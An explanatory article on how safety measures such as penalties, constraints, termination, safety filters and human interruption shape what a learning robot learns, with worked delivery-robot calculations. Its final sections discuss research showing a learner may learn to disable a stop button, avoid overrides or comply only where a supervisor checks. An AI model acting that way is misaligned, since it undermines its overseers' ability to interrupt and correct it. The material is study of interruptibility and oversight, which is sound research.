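# Safety constraints outside the reward function in robot learning

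## Where safety enters a learning robot

A learning robot gets at least part of its behaviour from practice or recorded examples instead of rules that engineers wrote by hand. In reinforcement learning, the method behind much of this research, the robot tries actions, receives a number for each step from a formula called the reward function, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that collects higher numbers. Much of what protects the robot and the people around it lies outside that formula, such as software that overrides dangerous commands or a supervisor with a stop button. These safeguards also affect what the robot learns, but how strongly and in which direction depends on where they are placed.

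*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) splits the safe learning problem into a model of how the robot moves, a cost function that defines the task, and a set of constraints that define safety. This formulation separates the task from the safety requirements, but the training code of an actual robot often mixes them, so anyone who wants to know why the robot behaves safely has to look at both the cost function and the constraints.

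### States, actions and returns

A robot's state is the position and speed of its body, plus whatever in its surroundings affects what happens next. At each moment the robot measures part of this state and takes an action. The policy is the learned rule, now usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to an action. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained such a policy for the four-legged robot ANYmal. The policy's inputs are the velocity of the body, the direction of gravity, the angles and speeds of the joints, the previous actions and 108 measurements of the surrounding terrain. Its output is a desired position for each joint.

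After each action, the world moves to a new state. This change is called a transition, and it depends on physics, bystanders and the robot's own machinery. By convention, the learner's environment includes everything it cannot change at will, even the robot's motors and gears. This matters for safety because a device that overrides the policy's commands is then also part of the environment, and its overrides are part of how the world responds to the learner's actions.

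The reward function scores each step, and the return is the total over a run:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 1, all rewards count equally, and lower values give later rewards less weight. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over the possible random outcomes of a run. An event that changes no reward, transition or run length does not affect how policies rank, however bad it is.

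Imitation learning can work without a reward function. In its basic form, behaviour cloning, people perform a task while their observations and actions are recorded, and a network learns to predict the action from the observation. The builders of ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van in the late 1980s, noticed a weakness in this method. Human drivers never stray far from the path, so their recordings don't show how to get back to it. *DeepMimic* (2018) combined imitation with reinforcement learning, teaching simulated characters flips and kicks by rewarding them for matching a recorded motion.

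### A delivery robot with two routes

For example, a delivery robot might earn 10 for handing over its parcel and lose 1 for every step. It can take a short route of 4 steps or a long route of 8. It hits a person in 10% of runs on the short route and never on the long one. The policy chooses only the route, and a collision does not end the run unless someone adds a rule that it should. Later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

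With no safeguard, the short route returns 10 − 4 = 6 and the long route 10 − 8 = 2, so the robot learns the short route and hits a person about once in ten deliveries. A run with a collision still ends in a delivery after 4 steps and scores 6, the same as a run without one, so the robot would choose the short route even if it hit somebody every time.

Real robots can brake, swerve or wait. The example leaves those options out so that the sums stay simple enough to check by hand.

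### Seven places for a safeguard

| Safeguard | What it does | How it reaches the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Subtracts points after an unwanted event | Reward |
| Constraint | Caps a separately measured cost | A second score beside the reward |
| Termination | Ends the run after a fall or collision | Length of the run, and through it the return; data |
| Safety filter | Replaces a dangerous action | Transitions; reward only if designers add a correction penalty |
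| Human intervention | Stops the robot or takes over its controls | Length of the run, transitions or data |
| Hardware and low-level limits | Cap force, speed or joint range | Transitions |
| Choice of demonstrations | Shows some behaviour and omits other behaviour | Data |

A penalty is the easiest of these to add. The designer subtracts a fixed number from the reward whenever the robot breaks a rule or, in a variant that *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) mentions, replaces the whole reward for that step with a negative number. For the delivery robot, a collision penalty would lower the average return of the short route but not of the long one. However, the robot has to break the rule before it can learn from the penalty. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) classes penalties as soft constraints because the robot may try any action during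 training, can behave unsafely, especially at the start, and usually ends with a safer policy that carries no guarantee. A hand-written formula may also miss a detail that the policy then exploits, and even a correct formula does not guarantee safe behaviour in situations unlike those of training.

A constraint takes the harm out of the reward and gives it an account of its own. In one version that Brunke and colleagues write down, a cost c accrues at each step, and its expected total over a run must stay within a threshold d:

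E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_N₋₁] ≤ d

For the delivery robot, c could be 1 at a collision and 0 otherwise, with d as the average number of collisions per run that the operator will tolerate. The learning algorithm receives the cost separately from the reward and has to keep it under the cap while raising the reward. *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes* (2024) argues that a running total suits some hazards but is poorly suited to collisions, which happen at a single instant. The objection has force because the average can stay under the cap while individual runs go badly wrong. Brunke and colleagues also define stricter constraints that must hold at every step, either with at least a given probability or without exception.

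Termination can discourage harm without a reward term for it. In *DeepMimic*, the run ends when the torso or head touches the ground, and the character gets zero reward for the time that remains. *Learning to Walk from Three Minutes of Real-World Data* (2024) likewise uses a flag that stops a quadruped from accumulating reward after a fall. The robot loses the reward it would have earned in the remaining steps, so the size of the loss depends on the rest of the reward formula. Some designers also add a penalty. *Learning Velocity-based Humanoid Locomotion* (2024) subtracts 1 point when a humanoid is falling, exceeds its joint-angle limits or sinks below a body height of 0.7 m. The same formula gives up to 3 points per step for matching the commanded speed, so losing the remaining steps probably matters more than the penalty.

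Ending a run early also changes the training data. *DeepMimic* explains that without early termination, samples of characters struggling on the ground would dominate the early stages of training, and the network would use much of its capacity on them. Some runs end for reasons unrelated to safety. Rudin and colleagues reset their simulated robots after a fall, but also after 20 seconds, to keep them exploring new ground. For time-outs but not falls, they added the reward that the robot could still have expected, so that a time-out would not count as lost reward. At the time, the widely used Gym programming interface did not distinguish between the two kinds of reset.

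A safety filter works between the policy and the motors. It checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any that would lead to danger. The design in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) uses a model of the robot to check whether it can stay safe at all future times after a command, and if not, changes the command as little as necessary. Krasowski and colleagues sort provably safe methods into three families. Action replacement swaps an unsafe action for a random safe one or the output of a fixed failsafe controller. Action projection picks the safe action closest to the proposal, and action masking removes the unsafe options before the policy chooses. All three need a model that covers everything relevant to safety. As long as that model holds, they never allow a dangerous action, though they may reject harmless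 ones.

Under replacement or projection, the robot executes a different action from the one the learner proposed. Spieker (2021), in *Constraint-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, states that a policy does not learn that an external override changed its action, and so does not learn to avoid that action. Whether this is true depends on how the experience is recorded for training. Krasowski and colleagues list four options: credit the outcome to the proposed action, do the same but subtract a penalty, credit the outcome to the executed action, or store two records, one with the proposed action and the penalty and one with the executed action. Only the second and fourth options penalize the unsafe proposal itself. The penalty can be a fixed amount each time the filter intervenes or, as a correction penalty, can grow with the difference between the proposed and executed actions.

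Puze Liu and co-workers built safety constraints into the set of actions available to the robot. Their method, ATACOM, presented in Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), allows only movements that respect joint limits and avoid obstacles, much as a point stays on a sphere if its velocity is always tangent to the surface. Small violations remained in simulated air hockey because a digital controller acts in discrete time steps. The researchers also concede that safety at each step does not guarantee safety over a whole run, since a robot can avoid each immediate danger and still end up trapped.

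A person can do the filter's job. Krasowski and colleagues note that the replacement action may come from human feedback, in which case, as with a software filter, the learner sees transitions that its own proposal did not cause. A supervisor who presses the stop button works like a termination rule. One who takes over the controls can also produce training data, since the recording shows what a competent person does in the situations the policy handled badly. Unlike a filter, a supervisor usually has no written criterion, and two supervisors may stop the same robot at different moments. The roles can also be reversed, since the predictive filter could correct a human driver's commands.

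The machine's physical limits apply below the policy. ANYmal's network outputs target joint positions, which a separate low-level controller converts into motor torques. Brunke and colleagues give actuation limits as an example of input constraints, which are typically hard constraints. Such a limit changes the transitions but not the reward function, which can leave the learner without guidance. Once a joint reaches its end stop, every target beyond the stop produces much the same movement and the same reward. *Learning Bipedal Robot Locomotion from Human Movement* (2021) therefore penalizes joint targets outside the physical range, which pushes training away from regions where the policy can no longer affect the robot's state. In simulated training, a hardware limit shapes the policy only if someone has built it into the simulator. Rudin and colleagues used a separate neural network to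 simulate ANYmal's elastic actuators, which are hard to model.

Safety can also enter through the choice of demonstrations. If human couriers always take a longer route to avoid a crowded corridor, a robot that copies them will take it too, even though no reward or rule mentions people. The safeguard lies entirely in the data. Its weakness, as ALVINN's builders found, is that careful demonstrators seldom get into trouble, so their recordings contain few examples of recovery. In reinforcement learning, demonstrations can influence training through more than the reward. *DeepMimic* also starts practice runs at moments sampled from the recorded motion, so a character practices the middle of a backflip long before it can jump into one.

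### The penalty as a borderline case

Penalties are part of the reward function that training uses, but this section groups them with safeguards outside it because designers often leave them out when they state what the robot is for. Rudin and colleagues describe the task as walking across challenging terrain while following commands for heading and speed. Their reward adds up nine terms, and several have no counterpart in that description: they penalise joint torques, joint accelerations, changes of joint targets, and collisions. Rudin and colleagues include these penalties to make the motion smoother and more natural. They also treat two similar kinds of contact differently, though the stated task mentions neither. A knee or shank that touches something counts as a collision and lowers the reward, whereas contact with the robot's base counts as a crash and resets the run.

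*Learning a Vision-Based Footstep Planner for Hierarchical Walking Control* (2025) combines rewards for tracking a desired velocity with penalties for torque, steps near edges and collisions of the front of the foot. It sets the total to zero whenever the penalties exceed the rewards, to keep large penalties from destabilising training. Once the total is zero, a harder collision cannot lower it. The size of a penalty therefore partly reflects what the learning algorithm can tolerate, so it is not a reliable measure of how serious the designers considered the harm.

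A collision penalty arguably belongs to the goal, since nobody wants a delivery that injures someone. On that view, the designers' one-line description of the goal was incomplete, and the reward function completes it. This is convincing for collisions with people but less so for torque, which designers limit mainly because of its effect on the motors and the gait. *Safety Filtering While Training* takes the opposite view, at least of penalties on a filter's corrections. It says that these penalties encourage safety, but that a policy trained with them does not maximise the "true reward", which excludes them.

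The difference matters to anyone writing a reward function. The delivery company would probably describe its robot's job as bringing parcels quickly, and a reward of 10 points per delivery and −1 per step matches that description. A robot rebuilt from the description takes the short route, but one trained with a copy of the original code, which includes a collision penalty, may well take the long one.

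## What theory says about penalties, constraints and terminations

A collision penalty moves the delivery robot to the long route only if the penalty is large enough. Without a penalty, the average return is 6 on the short route and 2 on the long route. The robot hits someone in 10% of runs on the short route, so a penalty of P points lowers that route's average return to 6 − 0.1P. The two routes tie when P is 40, and the robot learns the long route if P is any higher.

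The figure of 40 depends on the step cost, the lengths of the routes and the collision rate, not on how badly people get hurt. If the corridor becomes busier and the collision rate doubles to 20%, a penalty of 20 is enough. If the rate drops to 2%, the penalty has to be 200. A designer who picks a penalty decides how much reward the robot loses per collision, but cannot tell how many collisions will result without knowing the rest of the environment.

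### From a price to a limit

A designer can instead state how many collisions are tolerable and leave the price to the training algorithm. The usual framework for this is the constrained Markov decision process, and the usual reference for its theory is Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name. An ordinary Markov decision process is the usual setting of states, actions, transitions and rewards. "Markov" means that each transition depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the robot got there. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with its own limit. With a single cost, the problem is to

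maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where R(π) is the expected return of the policy π, C(π) is its expected total cost per run, and d is the limit.

Suppose the delivery company tolerates a collision in 5% of runs. Always taking the short route exceeds this limit, and always taking the long route uses none of it. The best policy takes each route half the time, for a collision rate of 5% and a return of 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. This policy is random, as is typical of constrained problems, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process has at least one best policy that always makes the same choice in a given state.

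To solve the constrained problem, most methods fold the limit back into a single score, called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is at least zero. A policy loses λ points for each unit of cost above the limit d and gains λ points for each unit below it. Since λd is the same for every policy, it doesn't affect which policy is best, so finding the best policy for a given λ is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc at each step. For the delivery robot, a multiplier of 40 is the same as a penalty of 40 per collision.

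The difference from a hand-written penalty is that training adjusts λ. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, describe a loop with two steps. First, the algorithm holds λ fixed and trains a policy on the penalised reward. Then it measures the policy's cost and updates the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d))

The step size η controls how fast λ changes. The penalty rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy stays below it.

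With η = 120 and λ starting at 0, the delivery robot first learns the short route. Its collision rate is 5 percentage points over the limit, so λ rises by 120 × 0.05 = 6. The same thing happens in each of the next six rounds, until λ reaches 42 and the robot switches to the long route. Now it has no collisions and is 5 points under the limit, so λ falls back to 36 and the robot returns to the short route. From then on λ alternates between 36 and 42, and the robot alternates between always taking the short route and always taking the long one. (This assumes that training finds the best policy in every round and measures collision rates without error.)

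Running each round of training to the end takes a lot of computing, so practical algorithms usually update the policy and the multiplier together, with the policy changing faster. ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* reimplements one such algorithm, Reward Constrained Policy Optimization, on a simulated two-legged runner with a limit on average motor torque. With the multiplier fixed at 10 or 100, the runner applied no torque and stood still. With the multiplier at or near zero, it ran, but its hectic steps made it stumble. The version that adjusted its own multiplier moved forward and respected the limit, even though the multiplier had a higher learning rate than the policy, which violates an assumption of the original method. One simulated task is limited evidence, but it illustrates why a fixed weight is hard to choose. The useful range depends on the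 scales of the reward and the constrained quantity, so it differs between environments.

### What a zero duality gap guarantees

For any λ, the maximum of the Lagrangian is an upper bound on the return of the best policy within the limit, because the penalty term never lowers the score of a policy within the limit and may raise it. For the delivery robot, always taking the short route scores 6 − 0.05λ and always taking the long route scores 2 + 0.05λ, and the bound is the larger of the two. It is lowest at λ = 40, where both scores equal 4. The best policy under the 5% limit also returns 4, so the duality gap, which is the difference between the lowest bound and the true optimum, is zero.

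Paternain and colleagues proved that constrained reinforcement learning has no duality gap, meaning that the constrained problem and its Lagrangian dual have the same optimal value, if rewards are bounded and at least one policy satisfies every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). Non-convex problems such as this one often do have a gap. The proof uses the frequency with which a policy visits each combination of state and action. Any weighted average of two policies' visit frequencies can also be achieved by some policy, so the curve of best return against permitted cost is concave.

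The proof covers all possible policies, whereas a real robot uses a neural network of limited size. Paternain and colleagues show that a gap remains for networks, with an upper bound proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the network's worst error in imitating an arbitrary policy and γ is the discount factor. The bound is therefore looser when later rewards count for more. They tested this on a grid with two bridges, where the shortest path crosses an unsafe bridge that the agent must avoid with 99% probability. The gap practically vanished when an exact planner solved each round. It grew when the agent had to treat neighbouring squares as one, and with the coarsest grouping the agent could not learn a successful policy.

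They also concede that most networks used in practice output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its spread. This matters especially for constrained problems, whose solutions are often random. A network that outputs one average steering angle cannot represent a policy that steers left half the time and right half the time, and the average of the two angles may point at the wall between them.

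Uncertainty about the environment can also create a duality gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which the transition probabilities are known only to lie within a range. The gap is above zero in this example and disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. Robots trained in simulation usually face this kind of uncertainty, because real friction, motor response and bystanders differ somewhat from those in the simulator.

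Even when the gap is zero, the right multiplier does not determine the right policy. At a fixed penalty of 40, the delivery robot's short route returns 6 − 4 = 2, the long route also returns 2, and so does every mixture of the two. The half-and-half policy is optimal, but so is always taking the short route, which causes twice the permitted number of collisions. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with a two-action example. Only one penalty makes the correct mixture optimal, and that penalty makes every other mixture optimal too. The paper concludes that penalties alone are ill-suited to problems that allow a non-zero risk.

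The same argument applies to tasks without collisions. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a patrol robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third place between them. For almost any weighting of the three rewards, the best policy either stays in one region permanently or divides its time in a way that misses the requirement. The exception is the weighting that makes all places worth the same, under which every policy is optimal.

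This explains why the delivery robot kept switching routes during training. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that the switching is harmless as long as the loop continues, because over a long time the behaviour satisfies the limits on average and comes close to the best return. But if engineers stop training and install the most recent policy, the robot's collision rate will be either 0% or 10%, never 5%, depending on the round in which they stop.

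One remedy is to keep all the policies from training and pick one at random for each run. This takes a lot of storage for large networks, and averaging the networks' weights does not average their behaviour. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead make the multiplier an input to the policy and keep updating it after deployment. The multiplier then records how far the robot has fallen behind its requirements. In a simulated patrol of four regions, all 100 test runs met the requirements.

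Limiting a long-run average is sensible for time spent in a region, but it causes a problem for collisions. After a stretch without accidents, the multiplier falls and the robot returns to the dangerous route because its average is still below the limit. The method solves the problem as stated, so the objection is to stating a collision limit as a long-run average.

### Termination as a hidden penalty

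Suppose the designer now makes a collision end the run, and that collisions on the short route happen at step 2. A run with a collision then scores −2, because the robot loses one point for each of the two steps and delivers nothing. The average return of the short route is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−2) = 5.2, still well above the long route's 2 points, so the robot keeps taking the short route and hitting people.

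Termination lowers the score of a run with a collision from 6 to −2, the same effect as a penalty of 8, because the robot loses the 10 points for the delivery but avoids losing 2 on the remaining steps. The designer would have to add an explicit penalty of 32 to reach the break-even figure of 40.

The hidden penalty can also have the wrong sign. If the delivery reward is 1 instead of 10, a completed run on the short route scores 1 − 4 = −3, while a run that ends in a collision at step 2 still scores −2. The collision avoids two step penalties of 1 point each and loses only the 1-point delivery reward, so termination adds 1 point to the score.

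| Setting | Short route, completed | Short route, ended by collision | Short route, average | Long route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery worth 10 | 6 | −2 | 5.2 | 2 |
| Delivery worth 10, extra penalty of 32 | 6 | −34 | 2 | 2 |
| Delivery worth 1 | −3 | −2 | −2.9 | −7 |

In the last row, the robot would choose a more dangerous corridor if it had one. A route of the same length with a 50% collision rate would return −2.5, which is higher than −2.9. A designer who reads the code could easily miss this, because the reward function has no collision term and the termination rule looks like a safety measure.

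A bonus for every step the robot stays in operation would make a collision lower the score instead of raising it, but would also reward longer routes. With 2 extra points per step and a delivery worth 1, a completed short run scores 5 and one cut off at step 2 scores 2, so a collision lowers the score by 3 points. The long route, which is the safe one, now scores 9, mostly because it has more steps. The robot takes it, but would also do so if it were the dangerous route.

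*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) proposes ending a run at every violation so that ordinary learning algorithms can handle constrained tasks. The reasoning is that an ideal policy never violates the constraint, so it does not need to learn what to do afterwards. Ending bad runs early also leaves fewer behaviours to search through. But as the delivery robot shows, ending the run does not by itself make a violation unattractive, so the designer has to check what the robot loses when the run ends.

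The reward for ending in failure still needs checking when a separate constraint limits the failure rate. *No More Hand-Tuning Rewards* (Van Havermaet, Khaluf and Simoens, 2021) describes a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and some squares can end the run in failure. Three routes satisfied the constraint on the failure rate. When ending in failure gave a reward of 0, the riskiest of the three scored best, because failing early saved steps. At −100, a long, risk-free detour scored best. The intended route scored best at −10, but the researchers could choose that value only because they already knew which route they wanted.

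The example is somewhat extreme because its constraint allowed failure in up to 90% of runs. The published returns imply that the riskiest route failed in 87.5% of runs and the intended one in 10%, so a limit of 20% would have ruled out the riskiest route. It would not have prevented the excessive caution at −100. Van Havermaet and colleagues propose removing the failure reward from the part of the algorithm that raises the return, so that only the constraint discourages failure.

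### The smallest penalty that is enough

If the company tolerates no collisions, the problem with mixtures disappears. Any penalty above 40 makes the long route the only best choice, and 4,000 leads to the same policy as 41. Massiani and colleagues proved a general version of this for systems without randomness. They call a state viable if some sequence of actions from there avoids failure forever. If a robot in a non-viable state always fails within a known maximum time, there is a finite penalty above which every optimal policy avoids failure from every viable state. These policies also earn as much reward as any safe policy can, however large the penalty.

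The minimum penalty depends on how much reward the robot can collect after passing the point of no return, how poor the worst viable state is, and how long failure takes to arrive. The delay has the strongest effect, because discounting shrinks a late penalty. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf that loses reward while it drives and, because of a badly designed reward function, gains reward while it falls. Their formula gives a minimum penalty of about 4.4 if the fall takes 1 unit of time and about 39 if it takes 3. They therefore advise penalising the earliest event that makes failure inevitable, which in this example is leaving the shelf rather than hitting the floor.

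The penalty needed to guarantee safety depends on the rest of the reward function. In a simplified satellite simulation, Massiani and colleagues first gave a reward only for reaching the target orbit, and any penalty above zero was sufficient. They then rewarded the satellite for being near the target height at any speed. The required penalty rose to 111 because this rewarded some states in which the satellite's speed made a crash or a loss of contact unavoidable. A third reward function, which discouraged high speed and thruster use, needed a penalty of 136 because it scored some safe states lower than unsafe ones. Changing the task reward while keeping the old penalty can therefore remove the safety guarantee.

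Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for the smallest sufficient penalty in environments with randomness, where even the safest policy may sometimes fail. Their aim is a penalty that minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state, whatever the task reward. In their setting, entering such a state ends the run, and the penalty replaces the reward for that step. They propose

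penalty = (highest reward − lowest reward) × D / C

with the size of the lowest ordinary reward as a minimum. D, the diameter, is the largest expected number of steps that any policy needs to finish from any state. C, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy changes the probability of a safe ending, and takes the smallest such difference between any two policies. A larger D means that more task reward is at stake. A smaller C means that the robot's choices have less influence on whether it fails, so each failure has to cost more for the difference to show up in the average return.

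For the delivery robot with termination, step rewards range from −1 to 9, the longest route has 8 steps, and the choice of route changes the probability of a collision by 0.1. The formula gives a penalty of 10 × 8 / 0.1 = 800, but direct calculation shows that any penalty above 33 is enough (the earlier figure of 32 was added to the ordinary step cost, which the penalty here replaces). This contradicts the claim, part of the theorem in *ROSARL*, that any penalty below the formula's value makes the optimal policy unsafe for every task reward. The formula is more useful as a worst-case figure for a designer who doesn't know the task reward in advance.

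Computing D and C requires knowledge of every policy, so the practical version of the method estimates the penalty during training. It tracks the highest and lowest values the learner has assigned to any state and uses the difference as the penalty whenever the robot enters an unsafe state. This version leaves out C and relies on the estimate growing as the robot has more accidents. It needs no model of the environment, but the robot must fail repeatedly before the penalty is large enough. That is acceptable in a simulator but much less so in a corridor with people.

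An enormous penalty would in theory let a designer avoid all these calculations, but it slows learning in practice. Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the penalty between 0 and 5 on a small grid with lava, where a quarter of the agent's moves were replaced at random, and found that the agent took longer to train with larger penalties. Massiani and colleagues warn that large penalties can also cause poor exploration and numerical problems, and they recommend the smallest penalty that is large enough. They leave open whether their guarantee holds when a neural network approximates the values, because a very low value for an unsafe state can then lower the estimates for nearby safe states.

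### Expected cost and absolute bans

A limit on expected cost treats many small harms and a few large ones as equal if their averages match. A robot that scrapes a wall in 5% of runs, at a cost of 1 each time, has an expected cost of 0.05 per run. So does a robot that causes an accident with a cost of 50 in 0.1% of runs. A strict limit can also permit a lot of harm once many robots are in use. A limit of one collision with a person per thousand deliveries would allow a fleet that makes 10,000 deliveries a day to hit ten people a day.

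Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, consider this unacceptable for catastrophic failures and replace the limit with a ban. The designer specifies a set of failure states F, and the policy must satisfy

Pr(the robot never enters F) = 1

The policy maximises the expected return only among behaviours that meet this condition. Oh and colleagues note that the ban is a limiting case of the constrained Markov decision process, with an allowance of zero. At zero, Slater's condition fails because no policy can have fewer than zero collisions, so the theorem of Paternain and colleagues no longer applies. The result of Massiani and colleagues covers this case for systems without randomness.

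With a limit of zero, the adjustable multiplier rises after every round with collisions and never falls. In the delivery example with η = 120, it rises by 12 per round and reaches 48 after four rounds. It then stays at 48, and the robot stays on the long route. The last policy from training is therefore the right one, unlike with the 5% limit.

However, a ban only makes sense if some policy can comply with it. The long route was assumed to be free of collisions. If it carried a risk of one in a million, no route would satisfy the ban, and the ban would no longer distinguish the long route from one 100,000 times as dangerous. To avoid this problem, Oh and colleagues assume that disturbances such as wind or modelling errors stay within known bounds, and that the robot starts in a state from which it can remain safe forever. The guarantee holds only within those bounds, so it does not cover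 a pedestrian who runs faster than the model allows. Massiani and colleagues accept that where no state is safe against every disturbance, a designer should consider a limit on risk instead.

### One reward or separate limits

Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue for putting everything into one reward. They cite the reward hypothesis from Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, which holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single number. In their view, a separate cost function requires a new training objective and a second formula, which can be as hard to write as the reward. They add that constrained methods often tolerate frequent violations because users set the threshold too high. Massiani and colleagues mention a benchmark in which simple penalties did better than Constrained Policy Optimization, a well-known constrained algorithm, though this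 does not show how such methods compare on physical robots.

The half-and-half policy is the clearest counterexample, since no fixed collision penalty makes it the only optimal policy. Defenders of a single reward can reply that the counterexample depends on what the robot can observe. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the cost accumulated so far to the state and subtracts a penalty once the total passes a cap. Penalties can then reproduce several kinds of constraint. The reply works, but the designer has to keep a running total and choose a cap, which is most of the work of writing a constraint. The method also still needs a large enough penalty.

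It is also possible that nobody wants the half-and-half policy. A company that chose at random before each delivery whether to endanger pedestrians would have trouble defending this in court. If a random mixture is unacceptable anyway, a fixed penalty's inability to produce one is a weak objection. The objection remains serious for shares of time, energy budgets and motor wear.

The stronger case for separate limits is that people can understand and check them. Paternain and colleagues point out that a weight in the reward has no straightforward relation to the resulting behaviour, and that stating the limit is often considerably simpler. With a fixed penalty of 50, the delivery robot avoids the short route while the collision rate there is 10%. If the corridor becomes quieter and the rate falls to 5%, the return from the short route rises to 3.5 and the robot switches to it. Its collisions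 therefore rise from none to one in twenty deliveries because the corridor became safer. Under a 2% limit, the robot's collision rate would stay at or below 2% in both situations, provided training continued after the change.

Someone who believes that 50 points accurately reflects the harm of a collision would call the switch correct, because the time saved is now worth the smaller risk. No theorem settles whether harm to a bystander should be traded against speed at all, and that is where the two sides disagree.

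Limits, however, give the robot no reason to do better than required. Suppose the long route took 5 steps instead of 8 and returned 5. Under the 5% limit, the best policy would still use the short route half the time, gaining an average of half a point per delivery but causing a collision in one delivery out of 20. With a penalty of just over 10 per collision, the best policy would always take the long route. A designer can combine the two, so that the penalty discourages every collision and the limit still holds if the penalty is too small.

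## What theory says about learning when actions are overridden

A stop button or a safety filter overrides a robot's policy by replacing the action it chose with another. Penalties, limits and terminations change the robot's score or the length of a run, but the robot still executes whatever its policy chooses. Some learning algorithms adapt to overrides, while others learn the same policy they would have learned without them.

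### Interruptions that change the task

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes inside or go out and carry boxes in. Sorting earns 0.6, and carrying in a box earns 1 because it is the more important job. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, someone has to shut it down and bring it inside, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, which is less than sorting. Because of the interruptions, the robot learns to avoid the more important job, even though the reward function has not changed.

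In other settings, a robot that expects reward from what it is doing may learn to prevent interruptions, for example by disabling the stop button. Orseau and Armstrong want a learner that neither avoids interruptions nor seeks them. They note that deleting interrupted runs from the training data is likely to introduce its own bias.

They start by treating an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's policy instead of an event in the world. In state s, the robot then follows

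θ·I(s)·π_INT + (1 − θ·I(s))·π

where π is the robot's own policy and π_INT is the behaviour imposed on it, such as stopping or backing away from a cliff. I(s) is the probability that the state calls for an interruption, and θ caps how often the interruption actually takes effect. In the training data, it looks as if the robot had decided to stop.

They call a learner safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, its own policy ends up acting as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. Two classic algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ in this respect. Both keep a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and continuing from there. After every step, they move one entry of the table towards a target:

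Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the robot actually executes next

Outside, the warehouse robot can carry a box, worth 1, or shut down, worth 0. Q-learning uses the larger value, so being outside is worth 1 and the robot goes out. Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot executed, which is a shutdown half the time, so being outside is worth 0.5 and the robot stays in. These sums ignore discounting and later trips. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa in general is not. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. Its target uses a next action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the one executed.

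The proofs require the robot to try every action in every state infinitely often, so θ must stay below 1 during learning, although it may approach 1. One permitted schedule is θ = 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant of at most 1. With c = 1, about 7% of interruptions would have no effect after a million steps, and about 5% after a billion. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but gives the learner less experience of the actions the button prevents. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster without losing the guarantee.

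They also assume that the reward function is already correct. If rain damages the robot's electronics but the reward function omits this, the shutdowns may be the only sign in the data that going out is a bad idea, and a safely interruptible learner disregards them. Ignoring interruptions also lowers the robot's reward if they continue after training. The robot that keeps going out earns 0.5 per trip on average, when it could have earned 0.6 by sorting.

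Some writers on artificial intelligence had worried that a very capable agent would resist being shut down because shutdown lowers its expected reward. Orseau and Armstrong constructed an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, and proved that it too can be made safely interruptible. The result refutes the claim that resistance is inevitable, but it does not provide a design for a robot because no real computer can run this agent.

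### Adding the override to the decision process

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis from interruptions to anything that changes a robot's actions on the way to the motors. Their modified-action Markov decision process has the states, actions, transitions, rewards and discount factor of an ordinary Markov decision process, plus one more function:

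P_A(a | π, s)

A function can describe overrides by giving the probability that the robot executes action a in state s when its policy is π. Without overrides, this equals π(a | s), the probability that the policy proposes a. A filter that forbids an action sets its probability to zero. The same function can describe a human supervisor, a worn actuator, or the errors introduced by compressing a network to fit a small onboard computer. It can also depend on the policy as a whole, for instance if a supervisor inspects the network before letting the robot move.

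In an ordinary Markov decision process, several definitions of a good policy lead to the same result. Langlois and Everitt showed that they can lead to different results when P_A changes the actions.

The most direct definition is the policy with the highest expected return:

J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], with each action drawn from P_A(· | π, s)

Evolution strategies work this way. They try many slightly different policies, measure the return of each, and move towards those that scored well. Every trial runs with the overrides switched on, so the score includes their effect. A policy scores higher if it avoids overrides that would lower its return, whether by staying away from places where overrides happen or by proposing actions that do not trigger one. In a separate test, Langlois and Everitt found that a learner can end up complying only where a supervisor is checking.

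Q-learning instead looks for values that satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)]

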